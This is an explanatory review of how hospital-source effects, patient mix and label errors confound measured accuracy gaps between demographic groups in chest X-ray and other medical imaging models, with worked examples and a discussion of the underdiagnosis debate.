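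A drop in performance at an outside hospital is also ambiguous. The race network trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUC of 0.986 for Asian patients in Boston and 0.914 for those at Emory, in Atlanta. It may have relied partly on image features specific to Boston's machines, but "Asian" could also describe people with different ancestries in the two cities. Gichoya and colleagues' three X-ray collections all come from American university hospitals, which may have similar rules about who gets a bedside X-ray. Similar results across these collections are therefore weaker evidence for an anatomical explanation than similar results across hospitals known to image these groups differently.

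## When source and demographic effects can be told apart

A model may perform worse for a group of patients, or it may only perform worse at the hospitals they go to. Telling these apart requires two comparisons. The *source effect* is the difference in the model's performance for the same kind of patient at different sources. The *demographic effect* is the difference in its performance between groups at the same source. A single score for each group mixes the two effects if the groups use the hospitals in different proportions.

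### A gap that neither hospital has

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.90 at hospital A and 0.70 at hospital B, whichever group the patient belongs to. Hospital A treats 80% of the diseased patients in group 1 and 20% of those in group 2, and hospital B treats the rest. The pooled sensitivities are:

Group 1: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86

Group 2: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.74

The model appears to perform 12 percentage points worse for group 2 overall, although it performs equally well for both groups at each hospital. The source effect is 20 points and the demographic effect is zero.

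The next table keeps the same hospital shares and adds two cases with a real gap inside each hospital.

| Gap inside each hospital | Group 1 at A, B | Group 2 at A, B | Group 1 pooled | Group 2 pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Group 2 is 5 points worse | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Group 1 is 12 points worse | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

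In the second case, the pooled gap of 17 points is more than three times the gap at either hospital. In the third, the pooled scores are equal despite an underlying gap of 12 points.

The shares in these sums count only diseased patients because sensitivity depends only on them. Specificity needs the shares of healthy patients, which can be quite different if one hospital is a cancer centre and the other runs a screening programme. The AUC can't be averaged like this because a pooled AUC also counts pairs of patients from different hospitals.

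### Splitting the pooled gap

Let p₁ₕ be the share of group 1's diseased patients who are at hospital h, and s₁ₕ the model's sensitivity for them. Let p₂ₕ and s₂ₕ be the same for group 2. The pooled gap is Σ p₁ₕs₁ₕ − Σ p₂ₕs₂ₕ, where Σ means adding up over the hospitals. Subtracting and adding Σ p₁ₕs₂ₕ, the sensitivity group 2 would have with group 1's hospital shares, gives:

pooled gap = Σ p₁ₕ(s₁ₕ − s₂ₕ) + Σ (p₁ₕ − p₂ₕ)s₂ₕ

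The first sum is the within-source part, an average of the gaps inside the hospitals. The second is the composition part, which comes from the groups' different hospital shares. When group 2 is 5 points worse at both hospitals, the first sum is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05 and the second is 0.6 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.12, which add up to the 17 points.

*Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) traces the method to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who used it in 1955 to divide differences between two populations' rates, such as death rates. Economists use a regression version, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps. The paper shows that the two versions give identical results when the outcome is yes or no and the explanatory variables are categories, as they are here. Kitagawa's version needs only rates and shares, so hospitals could report how many diseased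 patients they had in each group and how many of them the model detected, without releasing individual records.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) compares these pay studies to the analysis of gaps in a model's performance. For a model, the first question is how much of the gap comes from different inputs, and the second is how much comes from different outcomes for the same inputs.

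### The choice of weights

The formula above weights the within-source gaps by group 1's hospital shares. The decomposition is equally correct if we weight them by group 2's shares and use group 1's sensitivities in the composition part. Kitagawa used the average of the two. The choice doesn't matter if the gap is the same at every hospital, but otherwise it can matter a lot. In the table, group 1's sensitivities are again 0.90 at A and 0.70 at B, and the hospital shares are unchanged.

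| Group 2 at A, B | Pooled gap | Shares used as weights | Within-source part | Composition part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90, 0.60 | 0.20 | Group 1's | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.90, 0.60 | 0.20 | Group 2's | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.90, 0.60 | 0.20 | Average | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.85, 0.80 | 0.05 | Group 1's | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.85, 0.80 | 0.05 | Group 2's | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.85, 0.80 | 0.05 | Average | −0.025 | 0.075 |

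In the first three rows, only hospital B has a gap. Few of group 1's patients go there, so weighting by group 1's shares makes the gap look small. Weighting by group 2's shares shows how much its patients would gain if the model worked as well for them as for group 1 at the hospitals they already use. This is usually the more relevant figure if group 2 is disadvantaged.

In the last three rows, the model favours group 1 at hospital A and group 2 at hospital B, so the group it seems to favour overall depends on the weights. The within-source part can change sign only if the hospitals' gaps have opposite signs, as they do here.

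Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in real data. In 139 subsets of intensive care patients, they divided the difference in death rates between men and women into a part due to measurements at admission, such as heart rate, and a remainder. They used each sex in turn as the reference. With linear regression, switching the reference changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, and 2 of these reversals were significant at the 5% level. TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables, produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

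The example they examine most closely falls short of a full reversal. Men's death rate was 3.5 points higher, and the admission measurements accounted for +2.1 points of that gap with women as the reference and −0.7 with men. Of these three figures, only the +2.1 was clearly different from zero. Their advice to report results with both reference groups is still sensible. If there are only a few hospitals, publishing the gap at each one is better, because readers can then apply the weights that suit their question.

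### When each group comes from one source

Now suppose all of group 1's patients are at A and all of group 2's are at B, and sensitivity is 0.90 for group 1 and 0.70 for group 2. The table gives four explanations of these results. The two middle columns are for patients who are not in the data.

| Explanation | Group 1 at A | Group 1 at B | Group 2 at A | Group 2 at B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
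| Only the hospital matters | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Only the group matters | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Each accounts for half | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| The model favours group 2, and A is much better than B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

All four fit the data perfectly. If the two effects add up, the data establish only that their sum is 20 points. A regression program given both variables may drop one of them, or it may divide the 20 points equally if it penalizes large coefficients. In both cases, the split depends on the program's settings. A million more patients distributed the same way would make the 0.90 and 0.70 more precise but leave the middle columns empty, so no algorithm could choose between the explanations.

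Geneticists have the same problem with laboratory batches, which can distort measurements of gene activity. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes experiments in which each batch contains only one treatment, so treatment differences are completely confounded with batch differences. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* describes how any unequal representation of groups across batches can create false differences between the groups.

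Separating source effects from demographic effects requires *overlap*, meaning that every source contains patients from every group being compared, both with and without the disease. A single hospital with both groups is enough to measure the gap at that hospital, but applying the result elsewhere assumes the gap is the same there. A sampling plan also has to provide enough patients in each combination of source, group and disease status. If A had only 20 diseased patients from group 2, a sensitivity of 0.90 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

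A single hospital can also be too broad to treat as one source. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different machines, so a gap between demographic groups within that hospital could still arise because the groups were split differently between departments. Comparing patients within each department would remove this effect but leave fewer patients per comparison.

An alternative is to compare patients whose images look alike, regardless of hospital, but this also requires overlap between the groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that if the inputs almost perfectly separate two groups, adjusting for the inputs will seem to explain any performance gap between them, whatever its real cause. This happens because hardly any patients in one group have similar counterparts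 in the other, so there is little data to test the explanation.

This problem is probably worst in chest X-rays, because networks recognise race from them so well. Jones and Glocker report that networks also recognised sex in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99. For the skin images in HAM10000, the AUC was only 0.72 for sex and 0.80 for age.

### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

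Even with overlap, a gap inside a hospital can have several causes. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, distinguish three by drawing causal diagrams, in which an arrow means "affects". They divide the information in an image into signs of the disease and signs of the patient's group. In an unbiased dataset, there are only three arrows:

- disease → disease signs in the image
- disease → label
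- group → group signs in the image

A model that uses the disease signs then gains nothing from also using the group signs. In symbols, P(label | disease signs, group signs) = P(label | disease signs). Adding one more arrow from the group in the causal graph is enough to break this equality.

| Difference | Extra arrow | What varies by group | An example they call fair | An example they call unfair |
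| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | group → disease | P(disease given group) | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Racial groups have unequal access to the skin clinic where the images were taken |
| Presentation | group → disease signs | P(disease signs given disease and group) | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of tissue density | Clinics refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease |
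| Annotation | group → label | P(label given disease and group) | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis on CT | Labelling software makes more mistakes in some languages than in others |

Each extra arrow makes signs of a patient's group useful in a different way. If prevalence differs between groups, these signs help the model estimate how likely the disease was before taking evidence of the disease itself into account. If presentation differs, they indicate what the disease should look like in this patient. If annotation differs, they help the model predict which labelling rule the annotator applied.

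Selection can have the same effect as an arrow in a causal diagram. In the skin clinic example, race may affect only which patients reach the clinic, not who gets the disease.

Jones and colleagues suggest judging whether a link is fair by imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used and asking whether the link would still exist there. For instance, age would still predict Alzheimer's disease, but a labelling program's errors on Spanish text should not affect a Spanish patient's diagnosis.

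The diagrams don't show the hospital separately, which limits their use for telling source effects from demographic effects. Jones and colleagues mention in a footnote that if the "group" is a patient's location, traces of the local machines count as signs of the group. Two of their examples of unfairness, ultrasound referral and report language, are differences between places. Separating source from group requires adding the hospital to the diagram as its own step, because each extra arrow could run through the hospital or bypass it.

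Suppose group 2's labels contain more errors. If this is because most of its patients go to a hospital whose reports the software reads badly, the path is group → hospital → label, and comparing patients within each hospital removes the effect. If doctors at every hospital overlook the disease more often in group 2, the path is group → label, and the effect remains. The second possibility is also part of the dispute over underdiagnosis by chest X-ray models.

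Annotation differences are a particular problem because researchers also use the labels to measure sensitivity. Suppose group 2 has 50 patients with severe disease, of whom the model detects 90%, and 50 with mild disease, of whom it detects 60%. Its true sensitivity is 75%. If doctors label half of the mild cases as healthy, the test set has 75 recorded cases, of which the model detects 60 (45 severe and 15 mild), or 80%. The model seems to work better for the group than it does because doctors missed cases that are harder for it to detect. Comparing patients within each hospital would not correct this, but relabelling the images to one standard could.

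### Does every fairness metric assume a causal structure?

Jones and colleagues use these mechanisms to argue that no measure of fairness is neutral about causes. They call this "no fair lunch", after a theorem that no algorithm is best at every problem. The argument has three premises:

1. A fair model is one that performs well in a setting without the unfair links.
2. No model performs best in every possible setting.
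3. Opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well, and a metric that suits one can be wrong for another.

Choosing a metric means assuming what caused the differences between groups and which of those causes are acceptable, and neither assumption can come from the data.

Not everyone accepts the first premise, which is a definition. A later paper, *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), describes a tradition that treats equality between groups as the goal itself. A health authority could require equal sensitivity for men and women without any view on why the sensitivities differ. But making the model worse for the group it serves better could also meet that requirement, and few doctors would accept that. The argument still allows equality as a target, but it shows that an unequal score alone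 is not evidence that the model or the dataset is at fault.

A calculation makes the second premise concrete. Suppose a disease affects 30% of the patients in group 1 and 10% in group 2, and is equally easy to see in both, with an AUC of 0.80 in each group. The model can recognise the group from the image, gives accurate probabilities, and flags every patient with at least a 20% chance of disease. Assuming bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier examples, the results are:

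| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 47% |
| Specificity | 56% | 90% |

If the disease rates are real, the model is working as intended, and equalising its sensitivity would make its decisions less consistent with patients' actual risk. But if group 2's rate is low only because its ill patients have trouble reaching the clinic, the same model will miss more than half of them once access improves. The scores are identical in both situations, so they can't distinguish between them.

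The premise matters less when a disease is easy to see. With an AUC of 0.99, the two sensitivities would be 96% and 92%, so one model could do well in either setting.

Pfohl and colleagues reach a compatible result by considering the best possible model under several causal structures. They found that none guarantees equal performance across groups, so gaps can remain even with large, representative datasets. They also worked out what researchers would have to hold equal for a gap to vanish.

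| How the groups differ | What to hold equal | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different patient characteristics, but the same risk for the same characteristics | The characteristics | The model doesn't use group, or is the best possible for each group |
| Different prevalence, but the disease looks the same | The true diagnosis | The model doesn't use group |
| Any other structure they studied | The predicted risk | The model is the best possible for each group |

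This weakens the third premise a little, because data can rule out some explanations. If the groups differ only in prevalence and the model doesn't use group membership, sensitivity should be equal across groups. A gap in sensitivity would then show that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one, because a network can use group membership without being given it, as in the calculation above. The second assumption is doubtful for chest X-rays, where networks recognise sex and race so easily.

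*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) calls it well known that completely different causal models can produce indistinguishable data. This applies to data that researchers have only observed, but they can also run experiments, for example by scanning one phantom on both hospitals' machines or by having the same radiologists relabel images from both groups. Such experiments can show whether the machine or the labelling rule contributes to a difference, but not whether the difference is ethically acceptable.

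Some evidence suggests that the distinction between mechanisms matters in practice. In their later paper, Jones and colleagues altered medical image datasets to create each kind of difference, then trained networks designed to ignore the patient's group. This training helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the difference was in presentation and the group was easy to recognise. However, they created the presentation difference by blurring half of the group's diseased images and none of its healthy ones, which made blur a sign of disease. A real difference in presentation, such as later referral, might give a different result.

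Adjustment can also hide a bad model. Suppose a model has low sensitivity at hospital B because few training images came from there. Adjusting for hospital removes the gap between groups, even though more images from B might have improved the model for everyone there. Pfohl and colleagues likewise warn that their own method can't distinguish a gap that even the best model would have from one caused by poor training.

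### When group membership affects which hospital a patient reaches

Insurance, distance and referral habits affect which hospital patients go to, and may send more of one demographic group to a hospital with older machines. The hospital is then on the causal path from group to outcome (group → hospital → image → missed diagnosis). Adjusting for the hospital removes the effect that runs along this path, which may be part of the disparity researchers want to measure.

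An evaluation should distinguish between whether the model works equally well for both groups when the same hospital takes their images and whether it does so in the care they actually receive.

| Question | Comparison | Gap, hospitals differ only | Gap, group 2 also 5 points worse at each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the same hospital? | Adjust for source | 0 points | 5 points |
| In the care they receive? | Don't adjust for source | 12 points | 17 points |

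A developer checking whether the model handles the groups differently needs the adjusted figure, while a health service deciding whether to use the model needs both the adjusted and unadjusted figures. In the original example, the model misses 140 of every 1,000 diseased patients in group 1 and 260 in group 2. Those additional 120 patients are missed even though the model has no gap between the groups within hospitals.

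The unadjusted figure is the right answer to the second question only if the benchmark's hospital shares are realistic, and those shares often depend on which collections its curators could obtain. If hospital A really treated 60% of group 1's diseased patients and 40% of group 2's, the pooled sensitivities would be 0.82 and 0.78, and the gap would be 4 percentage points instead of 12. Researchers can correct for unrealistic shares by weighting the benchmark's sensitivity at each hospital by the true shares, provided that the benchmark's patients resemble each hospital's actual patients.

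The composition part is the improvement that would follow if both groups used the hospitals in the same proportions, but only when the hospitals themselves cause the difference in sensitivity. Suppose the model detects 90% of advanced cases and 70% of early ones on any machine, and hospital A sees only advanced cases and hospital B only early ones. The sensitivities are again 0.90 at A and 0.70 at B, but sending patients from B to A would not help the model detect their disease.

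Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, address a similar problem in wage research. They asked how the wage gap between Black and white men in the United States would change if the two groups had the same test scores in youth. Family circumstances in childhood affect both test scores and wages, so the analysis must account for them. But comparing only men from similar families would also remove the part of the gap that comes from unequal childhoods. Their method adjusts for childhood circumstances when estimating the effect of test scores, but leaves the two groups' circumstances unequal.

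| What the two groups would share | Remaining gap in log wages | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | −0.41 | 0.04 |
| Childhood circumstances | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Test scores | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Both | −0.11 | 0.05 |

The last two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart, but they measure different things. For medical images, the hospital takes the place of the test score, and the stage of disease can take the place of childhood circumstances. To estimate what would happen if group 2 had group 1's hospital shares, researchers would find the model's sensitivity for group 2 at each stage in each hospital. They would average across hospitals using group 1's shares, then across stages using group 2's own mix. This keeps any difference in stage between the groups and changes only where the patients go. The estimate still assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the choice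 of hospital and how easy the disease is to detect.

Such a factor can also distort the comparison within a hospital. Suppose the model detects 95% of advanced cases and 75% of early ones in both groups. Hospital A admits group 1 patients at any stage, and half of them have advanced disease, but doctors refer group 2 patients there only when their disease is advanced. The model's sensitivity at A is then 85% for group 1 and 95% for group 2. Adjusting for hospital therefore creates a 10-point gap in favour of the group that has more trouble getting in. Comparing patients at the same stage would remove the gap, if the dataset records the stage.

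## Where gaps in accuracy between patient groups come from

Chest X-ray models miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about whether this comes from the models, from doctors' labels or from differences between the patients in each group.

### The underdiagnosis study

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on each of MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and on all three together (707,626 images). Each network predicted a list of diseases and a "no finding" label for X-rays with none of them. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share, among X-rays with at least one finding, that the network labelled "no finding". This is the false positive rate for the "no finding" label, so each false positive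 is a missed disease. They used one threshold for all patients, chosen to maximise the F1 score.

| Group with the highest underdiagnosis rate | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | Female | Female | Male | Female |
| Age | Under 20 | 20–40 | Over 80 | Under 20 |

They had data on race and insurance only for MIMIC-CXR, where the rate was higher for Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) report in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that among four MIMIC-CXR groups defined by race and sex, the highest and lowest rates differed by 12.2 percentage points. They calculate that chance would produce a difference of about 1.7 points, or 3.6 after allowing for repeated X-rays of the same patients. Chance is therefore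 a poor explanation for this gap. The sex gap in CheXpert was much less striking, and Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues call it slight in *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of their study.

ChestX-ray14 is the exception to the pattern. Its images come from the NIH hospital, which admits only patients with illnesses it is studying. The test set had only 37 images labelled "no finding" from patients over 80. Those images determine the overdiagnosis rate for this group, while the underdiagnosis rate depends on images with a finding. Both rates are imprecise because patients over 80 supplied only about 1% of the NIH images, or some 64 test images.

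Groups with more underdiagnosis usually had less overdiagnosis (disease reported in healthy patients). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reasoned that random errors would have increased both rates, so the network must be selectively labelling these groups as healthy. The pattern does count against random error, but it also appears whenever one group's scores are shifted relative to another's and both groups have the same threshold.

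Some of the gaps reversed under another measure, the share of patients the network called healthy who were actually ill. This share was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger than for older patients. Such a reversal can happen when illness is less common in the group whose ill patients are missed more often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and a model misses 30% of them and clears (calls healthy) 80% of the healthy ones. It clears 700 patients, of whom 60 (9%) are ill. If 600 of 1,000 older patients are ill, and the model misses 20% of them and clears 70% of the healthy ones, it clears 400 patients, of whom 120 (30%) are ill. The model misses a larger share of the ill patients in the young group, even though a smaller share of the patients it clears there are ill.

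### The objection and the reply

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the underdiagnosis experiment can't separate bias in the models from bias in the data, because the groups differ in their mix of patients, their disease rates and possibly the accuracy of their labels. They do not claim that the models are fair. Researchers can correct for differences in patient mix and disease rates by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds, but correcting for differences in label accuracy requires new labels.

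Disease rates in CheXpert differ by race and age. Among women over 40, the share with no finding was 7% for white patients and 9% for Asian and Black patients. Among women under 40, it was 15% for white patients, 14% for Asian patients and 21% for Black patients. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates across these groups.

The underdiagnosis rate counts only ill patients, so it doesn't automatically change with the number of healthy ones. It would change if the network recognised young patients and had learned that they are often healthy, or if young patients' diseases tended to be harder to see.

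The critics' second argument is that if doctors underdiagnose a group, a random split puts the same kind of mistake in both the training and test labels. Suppose a group has 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and doctors record 20 of the ill ones as healthy. The table compares two models.

| Model | Recorded underdiagnosis | True underdiagnosis | Recorded overdiagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the doctors' mistakes | 0 of 80 | 20 of 100 | 0 of 120 |
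| Is always right | 0 of 80 | 0 of 100 | 20 of 120 |

Such a test makes the harmful model look perfect and the perfect model seem to overdiagnose, which is a strong argument against using it to certify a model as fair. This flaw doesn't explain the 2021 result, though, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found less overdiagnosis in the underserved groups. They suggest that a model learns from doctors' mistakes and then also misses patients whom doctors diagnosed correctly. That would fit the pattern, but so would a model that had learned each group's disease rate.

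The labels are also noisy. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a test in which CheXpert's labelling software had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding" when compared with radiologists.

In a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues called for researchers to account for confounding before attributing a gap to group membership. The original researchers published a joint reply to both critiques. In their 2021 paper, they had already acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases and that disease rates differed between groups. They argued that underdiagnosis rates should still be equal, since missed patients are at a disadvantage even if a low disease rate is the reason they were missed.

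It also objected to separate thresholds for each group because small groups provide too little data to set a threshold accurately, the number of thresholds multiplies as researchers combine characteristics, and racial categories have unclear boundaries. The two sides are partly answering different questions. An unequal rate of missed disease can harm patients whatever its cause, but fixing it requires knowing whether to change the threshold, the training data or the labels.

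### Matching the test patients

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested part of the objection. They trained one network on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, then resampled the test images to include equal numbers of white, Asian and Black patients, with similar ages and disease rates in each group. For each label, they set a single threshold that gave a 20% false positive rate across all patients.

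| Error | Dataset | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease labelled "no finding" | CheXpert | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Disease labelled "no finding" | CheXpert | Matched | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Disease labelled "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Disease labelled "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | Matched | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Missed effusion | CheXpert | Original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
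| Missed effusion | CheXpert | Matched | 22% | 20% | 28% |
| Missed effusion | MIMIC-CXR | Original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| Missed effusion | MIMIC-CXR | Matched | 15% | 18% | 20% |

Matching removed the "no finding" gap in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC-CXR, which supports the critics on the label that started the dispute. But the gap in missed effusions between Black and white patients hardly changed.

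Differences in disease mix between groups may explain part of the "no finding" result. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that underdiagnosed patients were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have an effusion. In MIMIC-CXR, effusions appear in about 38% of abnormal X-rays from white patients and 26% of those from Black patients. If a model missed 10% of the X-rays with effusions and 30% of the other abnormal ones, regardless of race, its underdiagnosis rate would be 22% for white patients and 25% for Black patients.

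Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because the models also produced fewer false alarms for Black patients. On the matched CheXpert images, the AUC was 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for white patients and 0.88 for Asian patients. On MIMIC-CXR, Black patients had the highest AUC, at 0.90. The published confidence intervals for the matched sets are also too narrow. In CheXpert, the interval for Black patients shrank from 0.85–0.88 to 0.84–0.85 after matching, even though the researchers had only resampled the same 2,746 images.

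The researchers also tested each network on the other hospital's images, and the gaps stayed much the same. On MIMIC-CXR, for instance, both networks classified 25% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays as healthy. The researchers therefore think the composition of the test sets is a more likely cause of the gaps than bias learned in training. But both training sets come from American university hospitals and have labels from the same software, so the two networks could have learned similar biases.

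### Fair at home, unfair elsewhere

A model with no accuracy gap between patient groups at one hospital can have one at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using six chest X-ray datasets as well as skin images and photographs of the retina. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and race and sex together) and six training methods. They measured gaps in underdiagnosis for "no finding" and gaps in missed cases for the diseases. The largest gaps were around 30 percentage points, between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80.

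They measured demographic encoding from each model's frozen features, as Sutariya and Petersen did. Models that encoded the group more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models use demographic information as a shortcut. That is possible, but the correlation alone isn't enough to establish it. Some of the training methods were designed to suppress information about the group, and they could also have changed the gaps in other ways. Age is also hard to separate from disease, because signs of an enlarged heart or worn bones help to predict both.

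Glocker and colleagues found little sign that their disease model used race. When they trained a network to predict race and sex as well as disease, it detected disease no better, and its features for race were largely separate from those for disease. They caution that their method could miss weak links, and they found a small association between race and the effusion score.

Several of Yang and colleagues' training methods nearly closed the gaps on MIMIC-CXR with little loss of AUC, but the improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. For each of 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, they checked whether models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR also had smaller gaps on outside images. The correlation was negative in five combinations and positive but weak in three. Overall AUC carried over well in all 16.

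The reason follows from simple arithmetic:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change for group 1 − change for group 2

A model trained on CheXpert had practically the same underdiagnosis rate for women and men on CheXpert images. On MIMIC-CXR, its rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of about 3 points. Closing the gap at one hospital does not ensure that a change of machines, patients or labels will affect both groups equally.

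Some of the new gaps may also reflect differences between the outside hospitals, because Yang and colleagues usually merged the five outside datasets into one test set. By the figures they list, the NIH supplied about 39% of the merged images from patients aged 18 to 40 but about 1% of those from patients over 80. Comparing young with old patients in this set therefore also compares images from different mixes of hospitals.

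A separate analysis used only MIMIC-CXR results to choose among models, then measured the gaps between patient groups across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and patient grouping. Choosing the model that encoded the least information about patient group led to smaller gaps on the outside datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. This finding is worth following up, but the reported P value of about 10⁻⁹³ greatly overstates the evidence. The test used can't produce a value that small when comparing 42 results with 42 others. The analysis appears to have treated 1,000 resamples of the same results as separate observations.

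### How equal ranking gives unequal errors

Error rates depend on the threshold, but the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. In this invented example, every patient in group 2 scores 20 points lower than the corresponding patient in group 1. The model reports disease at 55 points or more.

| | Healthy patients' scores | Ill patients' scores | False alarms | Ill patients detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
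| Group 1 | 20, 30, 40, 60 | 50, 70, 80, 90 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Group 2 | 0, 10, 20, 40 | 30, 50, 60, 70 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Each group has 16 possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and the model ranks 15 of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.94 in both. Subtracting 20 from every score in group 2 doesn't change the order of its patients, but it moves one ill patient and one healthy patient below the threshold, so group 2 has more missed disease and fewer false alarms. With a threshold of 35 for group 2, both groups would have the same error rates.

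A model that recognises a patient's group and has learned that group's disease rate would produce this kind of shift, just as a model that recognises the hospital does. Differences in X-ray view can also produce one. Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed disease from 7.7 to 4.2 points by using a separate threshold for each view, according to figures that Lotfinia and colleagues compiled.

### Race and sex within one hospital

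Lotfinia and colleagues tested how common this pattern is, using 702,206 images from ten public datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images. They trained simple classifiers on features from 13 frozen public encoders, producing 133 models. Of these, 117 detected 13 chest X-ray findings. Each model had one threshold for all groups and hospitals, set to detect 80% of positive cases in the validation data.

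Among the chest X-ray datasets, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert included data on race, and the groups were split unevenly between them. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR, as did 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from CheXpert. The researchers therefore tested the hospitals both separately and pooled. They resampled whole patients rather than single images because X-rays of one person tend to produce similar errors. In the table, the gap is the difference between the racial groups with the most and the fewest false alarms.

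| Test images | Median gap in false alarms | Models with a significant gap in false alarms | Models with a significant gap in AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All hospitals | 21 points | 117 of 117 | 40 of 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 12 points | 107 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| CheXpert | 6 points | 54 of 117 | 0 of 117 |

Pooling the two hospitals' data produced many gaps in AUC that neither hospital had alone, and widened the typical gap in false alarms. For example, one pneumothorax model gave false alarms for 34% of Asian patients' X-rays and 11% of Hispanic patients' in the pooled data. But most of the Asian patients were at Stanford and all the Hispanic patients were in Boston, so this is largely a comparison between hospitals.

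The average racial gap in false alarms was still significant in 88 models when the researchers compared only patients at the same hospital, with the same X-ray view and in the same age band. This makes the gap harder to attribute to differences in those three factors.

The absence of significant AUC gaps is weaker evidence. In MIMIC-CXR, a typical racial gap in AUC had to exceed about 0.08 to be distinguishable from chance, and the median observed gap was 0.06. The researchers checked the test's power by assigning race at random and adding noise to the scores of the smallest group. Even when this created a typical AUC gap of 0.078, the test detected a difference only 64% of the time. A very large AUC gap is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one could still exist.

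Its results on missed disease are also limited. In the under-40s in MIMIC-CXR, the typical model detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients, with false alarm rates of 13% and 28%, respectively. The detection gap is in the same direction as in the underdiagnosis study. But when all ages were combined, no racial gap in sensitivity was significant at either hospital, perhaps because far fewer images have a given finding than lack it. "No finding" was not one of the 13 labels, so the study did not repeat the 2021 test.

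Gaps in false alarms between men and women were common in four of the five datasets tested but absent from the fifth, ChestX-ray14. Only PadChest had significant sex gaps in AUC, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of these models detected cardiomegaly, all of them better in women.

Age was different, because ranking ability also varied between age groups within hospitals, significantly in 64 of the 117 models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, on MIMIC-CXR, a model trained on images paired with text had underdiagnosis rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

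Insurance was mostly a proxy for age. Patients over 60 supplied 81% of the X-rays from Medicare patients but 28% of those from Medicaid patients. When the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, 116 models had a significant gap in false alarms between insurance groups, but only 18 did when the researchers also matched patients by age band.

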